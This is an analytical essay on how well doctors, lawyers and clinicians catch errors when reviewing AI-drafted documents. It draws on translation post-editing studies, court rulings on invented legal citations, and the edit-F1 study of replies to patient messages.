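The transcriptionists' job resembled post-editing more than the doctors' did, because they worked with the recording and the text had to match it almost word for word. They also handled errors far better than the translators in *QE4PE* handled planted ones, probably in part because speech recognition often produced nonsense. When the software turned the epilepsy drug lamotrigine into "layman will try therapy", the mistake was obvious. A language model would be more likely to write the name of a different drug.

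Errors that read well sometimes remained after every stage. One doctor prescribed oxycodone every four hours "as needed" for pain. The software dropped the words "as needed", and neither the transcriptionist nor the doctor restored them, so the signed document listed the opioid for every four hours, whether or not the patient needed it.

The transcriptionists had already fixed the easy errors, so the smaller share caught by the doctors doesn't show that relying on memory was the cause. Some doctors also appear to have barely looked. Transcriptionists mark words they can't make out with question marks and a blank for the doctor to fill in, and a doctor can notice these marks without a source. Sixteen of the signed documents still contained them, and in three cases the missing word was clinically significant.

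The study also gives some evidence of how well a second reader can count retained errors. Two annotators marked the same 33 documents, and each missed about 22% of the errors the other had found. Most of the errors that only one annotator marked involved small changes to ordinary words. This was about the easiest comparison possible because the annotators had the exact words each text was supposed to contain, which a second reader of an AI-drafted note doesn't have.

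### Discharge summaries

A discharge summary covers a whole hospital stay, but the doctor who signs it may have cared for the patient for only part of that time, such as the last three days of a three-week stay. She can check the draft's account of those days from memory, but for the rest she has to search the chart or trust the draft.

Zhou and colleagues' sample included 75 dictated discharge summaries. Of these, 90.7% had a clinically significant error after speech recognition, 16.0% after the transcriptionist's edits and 8.0% after the doctor's review. The final rate is about the same as for other documents, so discharge summaries might be no harder to review.

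But these figures measure only whether the text matched the dictation. The doctor had already gone through the chart, decided what mattered and put it into words. If she dictated the wrong date for an operation and the software transcribed it correctly, the study counted no error. When a language model writes the summary from the chart, it makes those choices, and the doctor has no memory of making them. The 8% therefore can't be used to estimate how many AI discharge summaries contain serious errors after review.

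For the days she remembers, the doctor is like someone correcting the note of her own visit. For the earlier days, unless she opens the chart, she is more like the people in Nitzke's experiment who edited without the source. The translation studies suggest that she would still notice a drug that makes no sense for this patient, but probably wouldn't notice if the draft put a second-week scan in the first week.

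Unlike Nitzke's participants, the doctor signing a summary has the source, the patient's chart, and can look things up in it. How well the translation findings apply to her may therefore depend more on whether she opens the chart than on whether one exists. A hospital could test this by planting errors in draft summaries, some about days when the signing doctor was on duty and some about days when she wasn't, and recording which parts of the chart she consulted. If the translation results are a good guide, she should miss more of the errors about days when she wasn't on duty, but this difference should mostly disappear when she opens the relevant entries.

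### Links from the draft to the recording

One clinician interviewed by Guo and colleagues complained about a statement in a draft, saying "I don't even know where it took it from". Some software tries to solve this by linking each sentence of a draft to the part of the transcript or recording it is based on. If the draft says that the invented patient stopped her blood-pressure tablets in March, when she actually stopped in May, the doctor can select that sentence and read or hear the patient say "May". This gives the doctor something close to the row in translation software that shows the source and the draft side by side.

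None of the studies of visit notes described here tested whether such links reduce retained errors. The nearest evidence is the experiment by Irons and colleagues, in which a few relevant paragraphs sped up checks with no apparent loss of accuracy. Links should therefore make checks faster, but they may not lead doctors to check more often. The translators in *QE4PE* missed many errors even with the source in view, so links that doctors open only when they suspect an error may change little.

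Links from the draft to the conversation would work better for some statements than for others. A date or a dose usually comes from one moment in the conversation, but a summary of a long discussion draws on many, and a finding that the doctor never said aloud has nothing to link to. A link can also mislead. If the draft reports tingling hands and the link leads to the doctor asking about tingling, a hurried reader may take the question as confirmation.

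The biggest limitation is that the doctor can only select sentences that are in the draft. Most of the words the Melbourne doctors added restored information from the transcript that the draft had left out, and no link in the draft would have led them to it. Software could instead mark the parts of the transcript that the draft doesn't use. But most of a ten-minute conversation rightly stays out of the note, so the doctor would have to look through many marked passages to find the one that mattered.

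## Legal drafts: which statements can be looked up and which cannot

A lawyer correcting an AI-drafted court brief has no recording to check it against, but can compare some of its sentences with a published decision, a statute or the evidence in the case. Other sentences can't be looked up, and a brief can also fail because of what it leaves out. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, describes AI mistakes ranging from fake cases to arguments that hurt the client, and says that court records can expose many of them, though not all.

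The lawyer has five things to check about the law in a draft:

1. whether each cited case exists;
2. whether each quotation is exact;
3. whether the case supports the point;
4. whether the draft omits a case that goes the other way;
5. whether this is the right argument to make.

### One paragraph, five checks

In an invented dispute, a tenant sues her landlord, Mr Dunn, for the return of her deposit. A language model drafts this paragraph for her lawyer:

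> A landlord who sends the list of damage late cannot keep any of the deposit. In *Harlow v. Penrose Estates* (2011), the court held that a late list "forfeits every claim to the deposit." Mr Dunn sent his list four days late and must therefore return the full $2,400.

The four days and the $2,400 are in the client's file, where the lawyer can check them much as a doctor checks a chart. The law takes more work. (The times below are guesses, to give an idea of scale.)

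The lawyer can check whether *Harlow* exists by searching for the citation in a legal database, which takes under a minute if the case comes up. If she doesn't have a commercial subscription, she can't assume that a missing case is fake. The test set in *Who Checks the Citations?* included 132 genuine citations that returned nothing from CourtListener, a free database of US court opinions.

The quotation takes another minute, because she can open the opinion and search for the phrase.

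Checking whether *Harlow* supports the point takes longer. Suppose the quoted words appear in the opinion, but in a passage where the judge summarises the tenant's argument before rejecting it. The search would find the phrase, and the lawyer might stop there, although the court decided the opposite. To catch this error, she has to read enough of the opinion to know whose view the passage describes and who won, which might take 20 minutes.

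Now suppose that in 2019 a higher court held that a landlord loses nothing by a short delay that didn't harm the tenant. The draft doesn't mention that decision, so the lawyer has nothing to look up. She can use a citator, a service that lists later decisions citing a case and flags cases that courts have since overruled. It will lead her to the 2019 decision if that decision cites *Harlow*. Otherwise she has to search for contrary decisions herself, and finding none doesn't prove that none exist. The search might take an hour, and she has to decide when to stop.

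Finally, if the tenant has dated photographs of a spotless flat, her lawyer might do better to argue that there was no damage than to argue about the late list. A lawyer can't look up which argument is better in a database, and lawyers may differ in how quickly they think of the no-damage argument, if they think of it at all.

If these guesses are right, the lawyer can confirm in two minutes that the case and the quotation are real, but she needs well over an hour to be reasonably sure that the paragraph is correct. She would spend much of that time even if she wrote the paragraph herself, but then she would read *Harlow* before relying on it, find that the tenant lost, and write something else.

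### How much of this software can do

*Who Checks the Citations?* tested whether AI could take over some of these checks. The researchers put errors into excerpts from appellate briefs filed before 2022 and asked language models with access to legal databases and the web to find them. The system that found the most errors, which used GPT-5, caught 84.4% overall, including 95.2% of altered quotations and 83.2% of misrepresented holdings (what the court decided), but only 52.8% of wrong page references. Free copies of opinions often lack the page numbers that lawyers cite, which come from commercial publishers.

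About six in ten of the passages this system flagged did not match a planted error, so a lawyer using it would spend much of her time on false alarms. A system based on Claude Opus 4.8, a 2026 model, was right about three-quarters of the time when it flagged something, but found only 62.8% of the errors. The tests also turned up more than ten citation mistakes that human authors had left in the original briefs, so lawyers were filing briefs with small errors before language models existed.

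In every planted error, the excerpt either cited a case that doesn't exist or misreported a real one. None of the errors was a missing contrary case or a badly chosen argument.

Language models can also be too ready to find support for a point. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, took passages in which a court cites an earlier case, removed the description of what that case held, and had models choose the right description from a list. In 1,670 of the 5,314 passages Demir replaced the right answer with a wrong one and also offered "none of these". Six ordinary language models still chose one of the wrong holdings in 38% to 86% of those passages. (They ran with little reasoning, and several were cheap models, so stronger systems may do better.)

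When Demir accepted the best model's answer only if a second, cheaper model agreed, the share of passages with a wrong citation fell from 18.4% to 9.4%. But the share sent to a person for review even though the right holding was on the list rose from 3.0% to 12.7%. As with highlighting in translation software, the reviewer gets a better idea of where to look, but here some of her checks are unnecessary.

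### Contracts and testimony have a document behind them

A contract mark-up is much closer to a translation than a brief is. The software shows each proposed change against the existing wording, so if the model has changed a payment deadline from 30 days to 60, the lawyer can see both figures in the same line. She can also compare a statement about the contract with the contract. Demir lists several test collections for legal AI that work this way. In one, ContractNLI, the task is to decide whether a contract supports a statement, contradicts it or doesn't mention it.

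The lawyer can check a summary of testimony in the same way if it gives a page for every statement. To check "the witness saw the van at 9 p.m. (page 112)", she turns to page 112. But if the witness corrected herself on page 240, the statement is misleading, and the lawyer won't find that out from page 112. It is also slow to verify that a long contract doesn't mention something, because the lawyer has to look through the whole contract.

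A lawyer can check whether the draft is faithful to the document by comparing the two, but the comparison won't reveal whether a 60-day deadline is good for the client, or which protection both sides forgot to include. A mark-up therefore requires both quick comparisons and the same kind of judgement as a brief.

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) describes a trial by Nielsen and colleagues (2024) in which 206 law students worked with complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit. Students who had AI highlights in the complaint finished 30% faster, with no measured loss of quality. AI summaries alone neither saved time nor improved quality. One possible explanation is that highlights keep readers in the source, while a summary gives them another text to verify. But the students weren't correcting the summaries, so the trial provides little evidence about how many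 errors an editor would leave in one.

### What legal research tools get wrong

A research memo draws on the law as a whole rather than on a single document. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested tools that search a legal database and then have a language model write an answer from the results. Some vendors had claimed that this method avoids hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. In spring 2024, the researchers put 202 questions to three such tools. They had registered the questions beforehand, so they couldn't select the ones that produced bad answers.

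An answer counted as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support the claim. Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on about 17% of the questions, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on 33%. Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions accurately, Westlaw's tool 42% and Ask Practical Law AI about 20%. The remaining answers were incomplete.

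These figures cannot be converted into a number of errors per draft. A single false statement made a whole answer count as wrong, which put Westlaw's tool at a disadvantage because its answers averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI. Many of the questions were also deliberately difficult. Seventy concerned law that varies between courts or has changed over time, and 22 contained a false assumption. The tools tested are also more than two years older than those lawyers use now. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026), a study of the market for legal services, reports that models have since become much better at legal research and reasoning but are still unreliable on demanding work with many steps.

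The kinds of error are more useful here than the rates, because many of them would get past a lawyer who checked only that the cited case existed. Magesh and colleagues describe ten bad answers from Westlaw's tool, four of which give the opposite of what the court held. According to another, a court recognised the property rights of people who made things in the online game Second Life. A lawyer who searched the opinion for that phrase would have found almost the same words, but the judge was describing an announcement by the defendant, the company that ran the game.

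Lexis+ AI presented a rule from an older California case as good law and cited *People v. Lopez*, the decision that overturned that rule. The link worked and the case was real. Magesh and colleagues consider errors like these potentially more dangerous than invented cases, because they are harder to spot.

Westlaw's tool also sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. The researchers suspect that the software was suppressing citations to cases that had a warning flag. If so, it removed the citation a lawyer would have needed to discover the problem quickly.

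To test their grading, the researchers had another person label 48 of the answers without seeing the first labels. The two sets agreed 85% of the time. This gives some support to the idea that a second reader can count errors in legal drafts, but this reader only had to sort each answer into one of three groups, which is easier than finding and counting every error in a brief.

*Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026) reports that experienced public defenders put 100 queries to NotebookLM, a general tool that answers from documents the user supplies. They gave it a small set of relevant briefs, but 66% of the answers still had problems. Some contained invented material, some missed a legal nuance and some were incomplete. A lawyer could find the invented material by looking it up, but would have to know the area of law to notice the other two faults.

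### Trials with law students and lawyers

Randomised trials compare people who work with AI with people who work without it. Most of the legal ones have used students.

Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024) gave 59 law students drafting assignments to complete with or without GPT-4. According to *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, the students worked much faster with GPT-4, but the quality of their work changed little or not at all.

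*AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) tested two newer tools on six legal tasks. Vincent AI retrieves legal sources before answering, and o1-preview, an OpenAI model from 2024, works through a problem before answering. The trial had 127 law students, according to the online research data catalogue Empirical Economics of AI (*Schwarcz AI-Powered Lawyering 2025*). The tools raised productivity significantly in five of the six tasks, by 50% to 130%. The gains were especially clear for complex work such as drafting persuasive letters and analysing complaints.

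*AI and jobs* (2025), a review of such trials, reports that Vincent AI mainly made students faster, particularly the weaker ones, and had a smaller effect on quality. With o1-preview, students were modestly faster, but their analysis became deeper and clearer. Schwarcz and colleagues report that Vincent AI did not increase the amount of invented content, but they don't claim the same for o1-preview.

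These results support the prediction that people finish sooner when they start from a good draft, and they show that quality need not suffer. They are weaker evidence about reviewing, because the students could use the tools however they liked, including in ways that aren't post-editing, such as asking o1-preview for counterarguments. Students also know less law than the lawyers who sign briefs, so they may gain more from the tools and catch fewer of the errors.

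Schwarcz has since described newer research in which AI did some of the revising. According to the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, stronger writers sometimes did worse after revising their work with AI. Possible reasons include tiredness, time pressure and too much deference to the software. If the finding holds up, an average gain could hide losses among stronger writers.

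There are few trials with practising lawyers. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* describes one by Tan and colleagues (2025), in which four software lawyers used a specially trained model to check whether datasets complied with their licences. They saved a lot of time, but the researchers did not measure changes in accuracy. The paper also reports its own randomised trial of a tool for reviewing default judgments in debt cases, where the court rules against someone who never responded. People who used the tool were faster and more accurate, which the paper describes as possibly a first for a legal task. The tool supplied highlights and citations, which fits the view that AI helps most when people can check its output against a document, though the trial did not isolate the effect of being able to check.

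No published study appears to have measured edit rates or retained errors in law firms. The trials graded finished work without recording how much of a given draft each lawyer changed or how many of its errors she left in. The closest study is from accounting. In *Assessing Human Editing Effort on LLM-Generated Texts via Compression-Based Edit Distance* (2024), researchers timed four accounting experts as each corrected the same 200 AI answers. But the experts were also given correct answers to work from, which a lawyer editing a draft brief doesn't have.

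A law firm could easily calculate its edit rates by comparing the model's drafts with the documents its lawyers filed. Counting retained errors would take a lot of work, because another lawyer would have to read every cited case and repeat the search for contrary decisions.

### Invented cases in court

Because there are no measurements from law firms, people often turn to court rulings on invented citations. The best known is *Mata v. Avianca*, decided in New York in 2023. In an injury claim against an airline, two lawyers opposed a motion with a brief that cited at least six decisions ChatGPT had made up. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* reports that the lawyers said their research subscription gave them limited access to the relevant federal cases. When the court and the other side questioned the citations, the lawyers stood by them and filed what they claimed were copies of the opinions,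 which ChatGPT had also written. The judge imposed a $5,000 penalty on the lawyers and their firm.

In *Ayinde v Haringey* (2025), the High Court in London considered two similar cases together. In one, a homeless man's claim against a London council, a barrister had cited five cases that didn't exist. In the other, a solicitor had relied on his client's own research, and 18 of the 45 authorities cited didn't exist. The court held that lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources before relying on them. By late October 2026, the barrister Matthew Lee had counted 100 suspected and confirmed cases in the UK in his *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*.

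US appeals courts issued several important rulings in 2026:

- In February, in *Fletcher v. Experian*, the Fifth Circuit fined a lawyer $2,500 and said it would probably have been more lenient if she had been more forthcoming.
- In March, in *Whiting v. City of Athens*, the Sixth Circuit fined two lawyers $15,000 each over more than two dozen fake citations and misstatements of fact.
- In April, in *United States v. Farris*, the Sixth Circuit dealt with a lawyer who had used CoCounsel, a product made for lawyers, and warned that tools from trusted legal suppliers carry the same risk.
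- In June, in *Lnu v. Blanche*, the Ninth Circuit fined lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months.

(These details come from Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, and, for *Whiting*, from Straight Arrow News' *Is it real or is it AI?*.)

Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps the most widely used list of such decisions. It had 149 cases in June 2025 and 690 six months later, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They're Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). Demir found 2,203 on 19 October 2026, of which 1,264 were from 2026. In 933 of them, someone had cited a real authority for a point it doesn't support.

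### Why the count is not an error rate

We can't calculate an error rate because nobody knows how many AI-assisted documents lawyers file. Vaquill counted 361 US entries involving lawyers for 2026, up to 10 October. That would be 0.36% of the total if lawyers had filed 100,000 AI-assisted documents in that time, or 0.0036% if they had filed 10 million.

The count of errors is also incomplete. Charlotin's list includes only decisions in which a court discussed the problem, plus a few in which someone alleged AI use but the court didn't confirm it. It therefore omits errors that lawyers caught in review, such as an invented case deleted from a draft, and errors that nobody noticed after filing.

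Many of the people on the list are not professionals. Vaquill found that 885 of the 1,492 US entries involved people representing themselves, and 587 involved lawyers. The list's growth is also hard to interpret, because lawyers may be checking less, but they are also using AI more, and judges now know what to look for.

The list probably also understates the errors that are slow to check. The other side's lawyer can expose an invented case in a minute, but she may have to read several opinions to show that a real one doesn't support the point. If a brief overlooks its best argument, she has no reason to say so. The list therefore can't be used to estimate how common these errors are compared with invented cases.

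The best available figures for how often models invent citations come from a controlled test in *Who Checks the Citations?*, which gave eight generations of ChatGPT models the same 92 requests for legal documents and looked up the more than 8,000 citations they produced. The share of false citations fell from around 25% with the earliest models to 1.23% with the best version of GPT-4o from 2024, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1 in late 2025. A citation counted as false only if the case didn't exist or the name and reference didn't match. These rates are for drafts that no lawyer had reviewed. The newer models also cited more cases per document, and less famous ones, so a reviewer has more to look up.

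### What lawyers have to check

In *Whiting* the Sixth Circuit said that no court filing should contain a citation that a lawyer has not personally "read and verified". For a brief with 40 citations, looking each one up at a minute apiece takes about 40 minutes, while reading the opinions at 20 minutes apiece takes more than 13 hours. A lawyer who follows the rule has to read every cited opinion, whether a person or an AI wrote the draft.

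The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) is more flexible. In the passage Vaquill quotes, the amount of verification depends on the tool and the task. This standard is hard to apply because lawyers usually don't know where their tool tends to fail.

Proposed rules focus on errors that a lawyer can look up. According to Demir, the State Bar of California has proposed requiring lawyers to verify that cited authorities exist and are accurate, and Texas has proposed requiring anyone who signs a filing to vouch that its citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated. The requirements for missing authority are weaker. The American Bar Association's model rules require lawyers to disclose decisions from the controlling jurisdiction that go directly against their client, but only if they know about them. A lawyer who signs an AI draft without searching for contrary cases may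 therefore never learn of a decision they would have had to disclose.

Lawyers, too, can delete a fake citation and leave the underlying error in place. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, a federal case in Oregon, someone had deleted fake cases from a filing but kept the statements of law those cases were supposed to support. The court held that this did not correct the filing.

### Lawyers who skip the check

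Citations to invented cases are the easiest legal errors to find, yet they still reach courts. This weakens the argument that reviewers miss errors because checking is slow or impossible.

The obvious explanation for invented cases in court filings is that the lawyers didn't check. A search in a good legal database would expose an invented case, so a lawyer who files one either never looked it up or asked an unreliable source, as the lawyers in *Mata* did. The rulings record many admissions of this. In Kansas, one lawyer used ChatGPT to help write briefs and three colleagues signed them without checking, according to Straight Arrow News. In South Carolina, a lawyer with 40 years' experience, rushing to finish a motion over a weekend, added cases from Microsoft Copilot without confirming that they existed, according to the National Law Review's *Don't Let Your Lawyer's AI Problem Become Yours*.

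When lawyers miss invented citations, this supports the view that translation findings carry over, since the translators in *QE4PE* also missed errors that were easy to check. An invented citation has the right format and sits in a plausible sentence, so a lawyer has no more reason to stop at it than a translator has to stop at a wrong number in a smooth translation. Giving people better sources won't be enough if they skip checks that take a minute.

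The threat of punishment doesn't always stop lawyers from filing false citations either. In *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, a New York court decided the case against a party whose lawyer kept filing them after several warnings. He included some in his reply to the court's order to explain the earlier ones.

But many of these lawyers were not doing what post-editors do. A translator in an experiment has to work through the draft, so the errors she misses are ones she overlooked while editing. Some of the lawyers in the rulings hardly reviewed the text. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a Louisiana lawyer whose clerk had found fabricated quotations in a first draft. He asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it. The judge then found seven more quotations that were false or misrepresented. The clerk's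 work is a small success for human review, but the lawyer's conduct is better evidence about trust and deadlines than about how well people edit.

Checking a citation also takes more effort than it seems to. A translator glances across a row, while a lawyer has to leave the draft, open a database and search, once for every citation. The source-text argument predicts that lawyers miss a larger share of the errors that take 20 minutes to find than of invented cases. It could still be right even though some invented cases reach court, if lawyers catch most of them and miss more of the slower-to-find errors proportionally.

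Researchers could test whether the effort of checking determines which errors lawyers catch by planting errors in draft memos for practising lawyers. Each memo would contain an invented case, an altered quotation and a misstated holding, and would omit an important contrary decision. If it does, lawyers should catch most of the invented cases, fewer of the misstated holdings, and fewest of the omissions. If they miss invented cases about as often as misstated holdings, the main problem is that they don't start checking, and the translation studies are a better guide to legal work than the source-text argument suggests.

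## Replies to patients: when there is no single right text

A patient writes to a clinic about seasonal allergies. They have itchy eyes and congestion, over-the-counter medicine isn't helping much, and they ask whether they need something stronger or an appointment. One clinician replies with a sentence of sympathy and asks which medicines the patient has tried and what has helped before. Another asks about fever, shortness of breath, other symptoms and recent medication changes, tells the patient to book an appointment, and says to call the triage nurses if the symptoms get worse.

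Both replies are reasonable. They come from *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026), for which three clinicians answered the same messages without seeing each other's replies.

A reviewer can check parts of a reply against the patient's message, which describes the symptoms, and the chart, which lists medicines, allergies and appointments. A draft with the wrong dose contradicts the chart, just as a mistranslation contradicts the source text. But neither the message nor the chart determines whether the clinician should ask about fever or suggest a visit. A translator never has to make that kind of decision, because the content is already in the source text.

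### How much two clinicians' replies have in common

To estimate how much of an AI draft a clinician would have to change, Seegmiller and colleagues devised a score called edit-F1, which compares the draft with a reply that a clinician wrote independently. A language model trained for the purpose goes through the clinician's reply one sentence at a time and searches the draft for something that means the same. If it finds a match, the sentence needs no edit; otherwise, the clinician would have to add it. Any unmatched sentences in the draft count as deletions.

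Two shares follow from these counts:

$$\text{share of the draft that can stay} = \frac{\text{matches}}{\text{matches} + \text{deletions}}$$

$$\text{share of the reply already covered} = \frac{\text{matches}}{\text{matches} + \text{additions}}$$

Edit-F1 is the harmonic mean of the two shares (twice their product divided by their sum). It ranges from 0 to 1 and is closer to the lower share than an ordinary average would be, so a draft can't score well by covering everything at great length.

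A match doesn't require the same wording. "I'm sorry you've been feeling nauseous" counts as a match for "I'm sorry to hear about your new symptoms", because a clinician wouldn't need to rewrite it. On 50 test cases, the model agreed with human annotators 96% of the time about whether there was a match.

Suppose the second clinician receives the first one's allergy reply as a draft. The draft has two sentences, and her own reply has eight. By a hand count, only the question about which medicines have helped appears in both. She would keep that sentence, delete the other and add seven. The kept sentence is half of the draft but only an eighth of her reply, so the edit-F1 is 0.20.

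That is close to the average. The three clinicians (a primary care doctor and two nurses) answered 40 messages, and Seegmiller and colleagues used each person's replies as drafts for the other two.

| Text used as the draft | Share of the draft that can stay | Share of the reply already covered | Edit-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another clinician's reply | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, told which themes to cover | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.26 |
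| Claude 4.5 Sonnet, basic instructions | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| GPT-OSS, basic instructions | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.05 |

(The last column doesn't follow exactly from the other two, presumably because it averages the scores of individual replies.)

The best model came as close to a clinician's reply as another clinician did. The difference between 0.24 and 0.26 is not meaningful, because the models answered 100 messages and the clinicians only 40 of them. The model still wrote differently from a clinician. Its drafts covered more of what the clinician wanted to say, but the clinician could keep a smaller share of each draft.

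The study had only three clinicians, and some of their disagreement may come from the different jobs that doctors and nurses do. But other conditions should have made the replies more alike than usual. The researchers paid the clinicians, asked what they would write if they had unlimited time, and gave them a form with a separate box for each theme, such as empathy, questions about symptoms, and what to do if the patient gets worse. The patient messages were also generated from a small number of real ones.

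Scores were lower against 300 replies that clinicians had actually sent, with the best method of adapting a small model averaging 0.15. To protect patients' privacy, the researchers didn't run the commercial models on these messages. Seegmiller and colleagues suggest that these replies were harder to match because clinicians wrote them under time pressure, often pasted in standard paragraphs, and had information from the record that the model lacked.

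The clinicians agreed more on themes (with a score of 0.62) than on content, but they still differed on some important themes. In 53% of the messages, only one or two of the three clinicians told the patient what to do if the symptoms got worse. Some clinicians told the researchers that such backup plans burden patients more than they help.

Asking patients doesn't settle which reply is right either. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) summarises two studies with opposing results. Kim and colleagues (2024) found that members of the public were more satisfied with AI replies than with clinicians', and that their satisfaction didn't always match clinicians' ratings of the information. Reynolds and colleagues (2024) found that both dermatologists and non-physicians usually preferred physicians' replies, although that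 study used the older GPT-3.5.

### Would clinicians make all those edits?

Seegmiller and colleagues interpret the scores as savings, so that a draft with an edit-F1 of 0.26 would cut a clinician's edits by about 26%. Shryock, in *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one*, instead reports that AI drafts often create more editing work than they save. Nobody edited a draft in this study, so it can't establish either claim. (Shryock also writes that the researchers analysed 146,000 real conversations. Nearly all of those were training data, and the tests used 700 messages.)

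Edit-F1 resembles TER, which compares a draft with an independent text, more than HTER, which compares it with a corrected version of itself. Using it to measure editing means assuming that the clinician has a particular reply in mind and will edit the draft until it says exactly that. The second clinician in the allergy example might decide that the first one's short reply was adequate and send it unchanged. Her HTER would be zero, but the edit-F1 would still be 0.20.

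The score also counts deleting a sentence the same as writing one. If the first clinician received the second one's eight-sentence reply as a draft, she would delete seven sentences and add one. The edit-F1 would again be 0.20, although deleting seven sentences takes a few seconds and writing seven takes much longer.

Small and colleagues (2024) had 16 primary care physicians rate AI drafts and replies written by healthcare professionals. According to Hu and colleagues, the physicians considered about the same proportion of each usable as a draft. This fits the finding that a model's draft is about as close to a clinician's reply as a colleague's reply is. However, the physicians were rating what they could use, and they may be stricter or more lenient with a real patient.

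An experiment by Chen, Guevara and colleagues (2024), *The effect of using a large language model to respond to patient messages*, is more revealing. Six radiation oncologists replied to invented messages from cancer patients, with and without GPT-4 drafts. Hu and colleagues report that the replies written with drafts were longer and more consistent than the unassisted ones. If the doctors had edited each draft into the reply they would have written anyway, the two sets of replies should have been similar in length and variety.

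This is good evidence of priming, and it means that edit-F1 probably overstates how much clinicians would edit. Accepting the draft may still have been reasonable, since a longer reply with more explanation may be better for the patient, and more consistent advice between doctors may also be an improvement. But the AI drafts also contained less direct instruction about what to do than the doctors' own replies, and about 7% of them posed a risk of severe harm or death. A doctor who is willing to send a reply she wouldn't have written therefore has to distinguish a different but acceptable answer from a dangerous one.

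### What happens when translators edit each other

The nearest equivalent in translation is *What's the Difference Between Professional Human and Machine Translation?* (Fischer and Läubli, 2020), in which professionals edited drafts that came partly from other translators. External translators first translated German documents for an insurance company from scratch. The researchers then mixed these translations with machine translations of the same documents, taking half of the segments from each. Ten of the company's own translators edited the mixture after being told it was all machine translation.

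| Translation into | Edit rate, human segments | Edit rate, machine segments | Human segments changed | Machine segments changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 2.2% | 4.7% | 13% | 25% |
| French | 7.4% | 8.0% | 28% | 38% |
| Italian | 3.7% | 3.8% | 27% | 20% |

In French and Italian, the professionals edited human translations almost as much as machine output. In Italian, they changed a larger share of the human segments than of the machine segments, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. So even in translation, an edit doesn't prove that the machine made a mistake.

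But a translator given a colleague's work as a draft made no more than about seven changes per hundred words. In Seegmiller and colleagues' study, by contrast, a clinician who insisted on her own content could keep only about a quarter of another clinician's reply.

These figures aren't directly comparable. Fischer and Läubli measured the edits people made (HTER), while edit-F1 estimates the edits they would need to make to reach an independent text. The studies also used different units, words in one and sentences in the other. The translators were told to correct spelling and grammar but leave style alone, and they had only 90 minutes for 150 segments, so they probably changed less than they otherwise might have. A fair comparison would need clinicians to edit each other's replies, or an edit-F1 score for pairs of independent translations.

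Fischer and Läubli didn't measure how much two independent human translations differ. The difference would probably be large on a word-based measure, but edit-F1 isn't affected by differences in wording. Two good translations of a leaflet should make the same statements in the same order, so their edit-F1 should be close to 1.

The errors the insurance translators flagged provide some evidence for this. They reported missing content in 0.7% of the human segments in English, 1.6% in Italian and 5.9% in French, so they found nothing missing in at least 94% of segments in each language. For replies to patients, a colleague's text covered about 25% of what the other clinician wanted to say. Flagging omissions and matching sentences are different methods, but the gap is far too large for that difference to explain all of it.

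A translator and a clinician therefore learn different things when they disagree with a draft. If a translator finds that a statement is missing, the draft is almost certainly wrong, but a clinician who finds that a question about fever is missing may just have a different approach from the person or AI that wrote the draft.

### How clinicians use the drafts

Clinicians can also ignore the draft and start with an empty reply, which translators usually can't do. In *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025) followed 100 clinicians in 14 specialties at a Dutch university hospital for 16 weeks in 2024. GPT-4 drafted replies inside the hospital's Epic software. For each message, the clinician saw the draft and chose whether to start from it or from a blank page. Clinicians couldn't send a draft straight away.

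The clinicians sent 919 replies and started from the draft in 529 of them, or 58%. That figure overstates the drafts' usefulness, because some clinicians may have chosen the draft by accident and then deleted it. The researchers therefore counted the replies with at least a 10% match to the draft. There were 227, about a quarter of all replies.

| How the reply began | Replies | Seconds before starting to write | Seconds writing | Total seconds |
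|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank page | 390 | 34 | 88 | 157 |
| Draft, less than 10% match | 302 | 54 | 100 | 171 |
| Draft, 10% match or more | 227 | 53 | 74 | 153 |

(Times are medians, so they don't add up.)

Clinicians who kept a substantial part of the draft spent less time writing than those who started from a blank page, but more time reading first. They saved four seconds overall, a difference that was not statistically significant. Clinicians weren't assigned drafts at random, so they may have used them for messages that were easier to answer.

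The figure of 227 depends heavily on the measure. The researchers sorted the replies by BLEU-1, a word-overlap score. On ROUGE-1, another such score, the replies with "less than 10% match" still shared 58% of their words with the draft, compared with 16% for replies written from scratch. One possible explanation is that BLEU gives a much lower score to a text that is much shorter than the one it is compared with. A doctor who cut a 50-word draft down to its one useful sentence may therefore have been counted as hardly using it.

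One of the Dutch replies went to a patient with norovirus who had asked about a stool test. The draft said that the virus can remain in the stool for up to three weeks and advised waiting until then. The doctor confirmed the three weeks but recommended waiting four weeks after the virus, explained what would happen if the result was high, and added some sympathy. The draft contained no obvious error, and another doctor might have sent it unchanged.

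Use of the drafts also varied widely between specialties, from all 27 replies in orthopaedics to 21% of replies in oncology, although every specialty had the same prompts. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues didn't ask the clinicians why.

Use has generally been lower in American hospitals. Hu and colleagues list pilots in which clinicians used 12%, 17.5% and 20% of the drafts. The 17.5% figure, from Afshar and colleagues (2024), later rose to 35.8%, but clinicians sent only 2.6% of drafts with few or no edits. In *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), 75 professionals in New York used 19.4% of drafts. The software there also drafted replies to the 80% of messages that nobody answered, so percentages from different hospitals may not have the same denominator.

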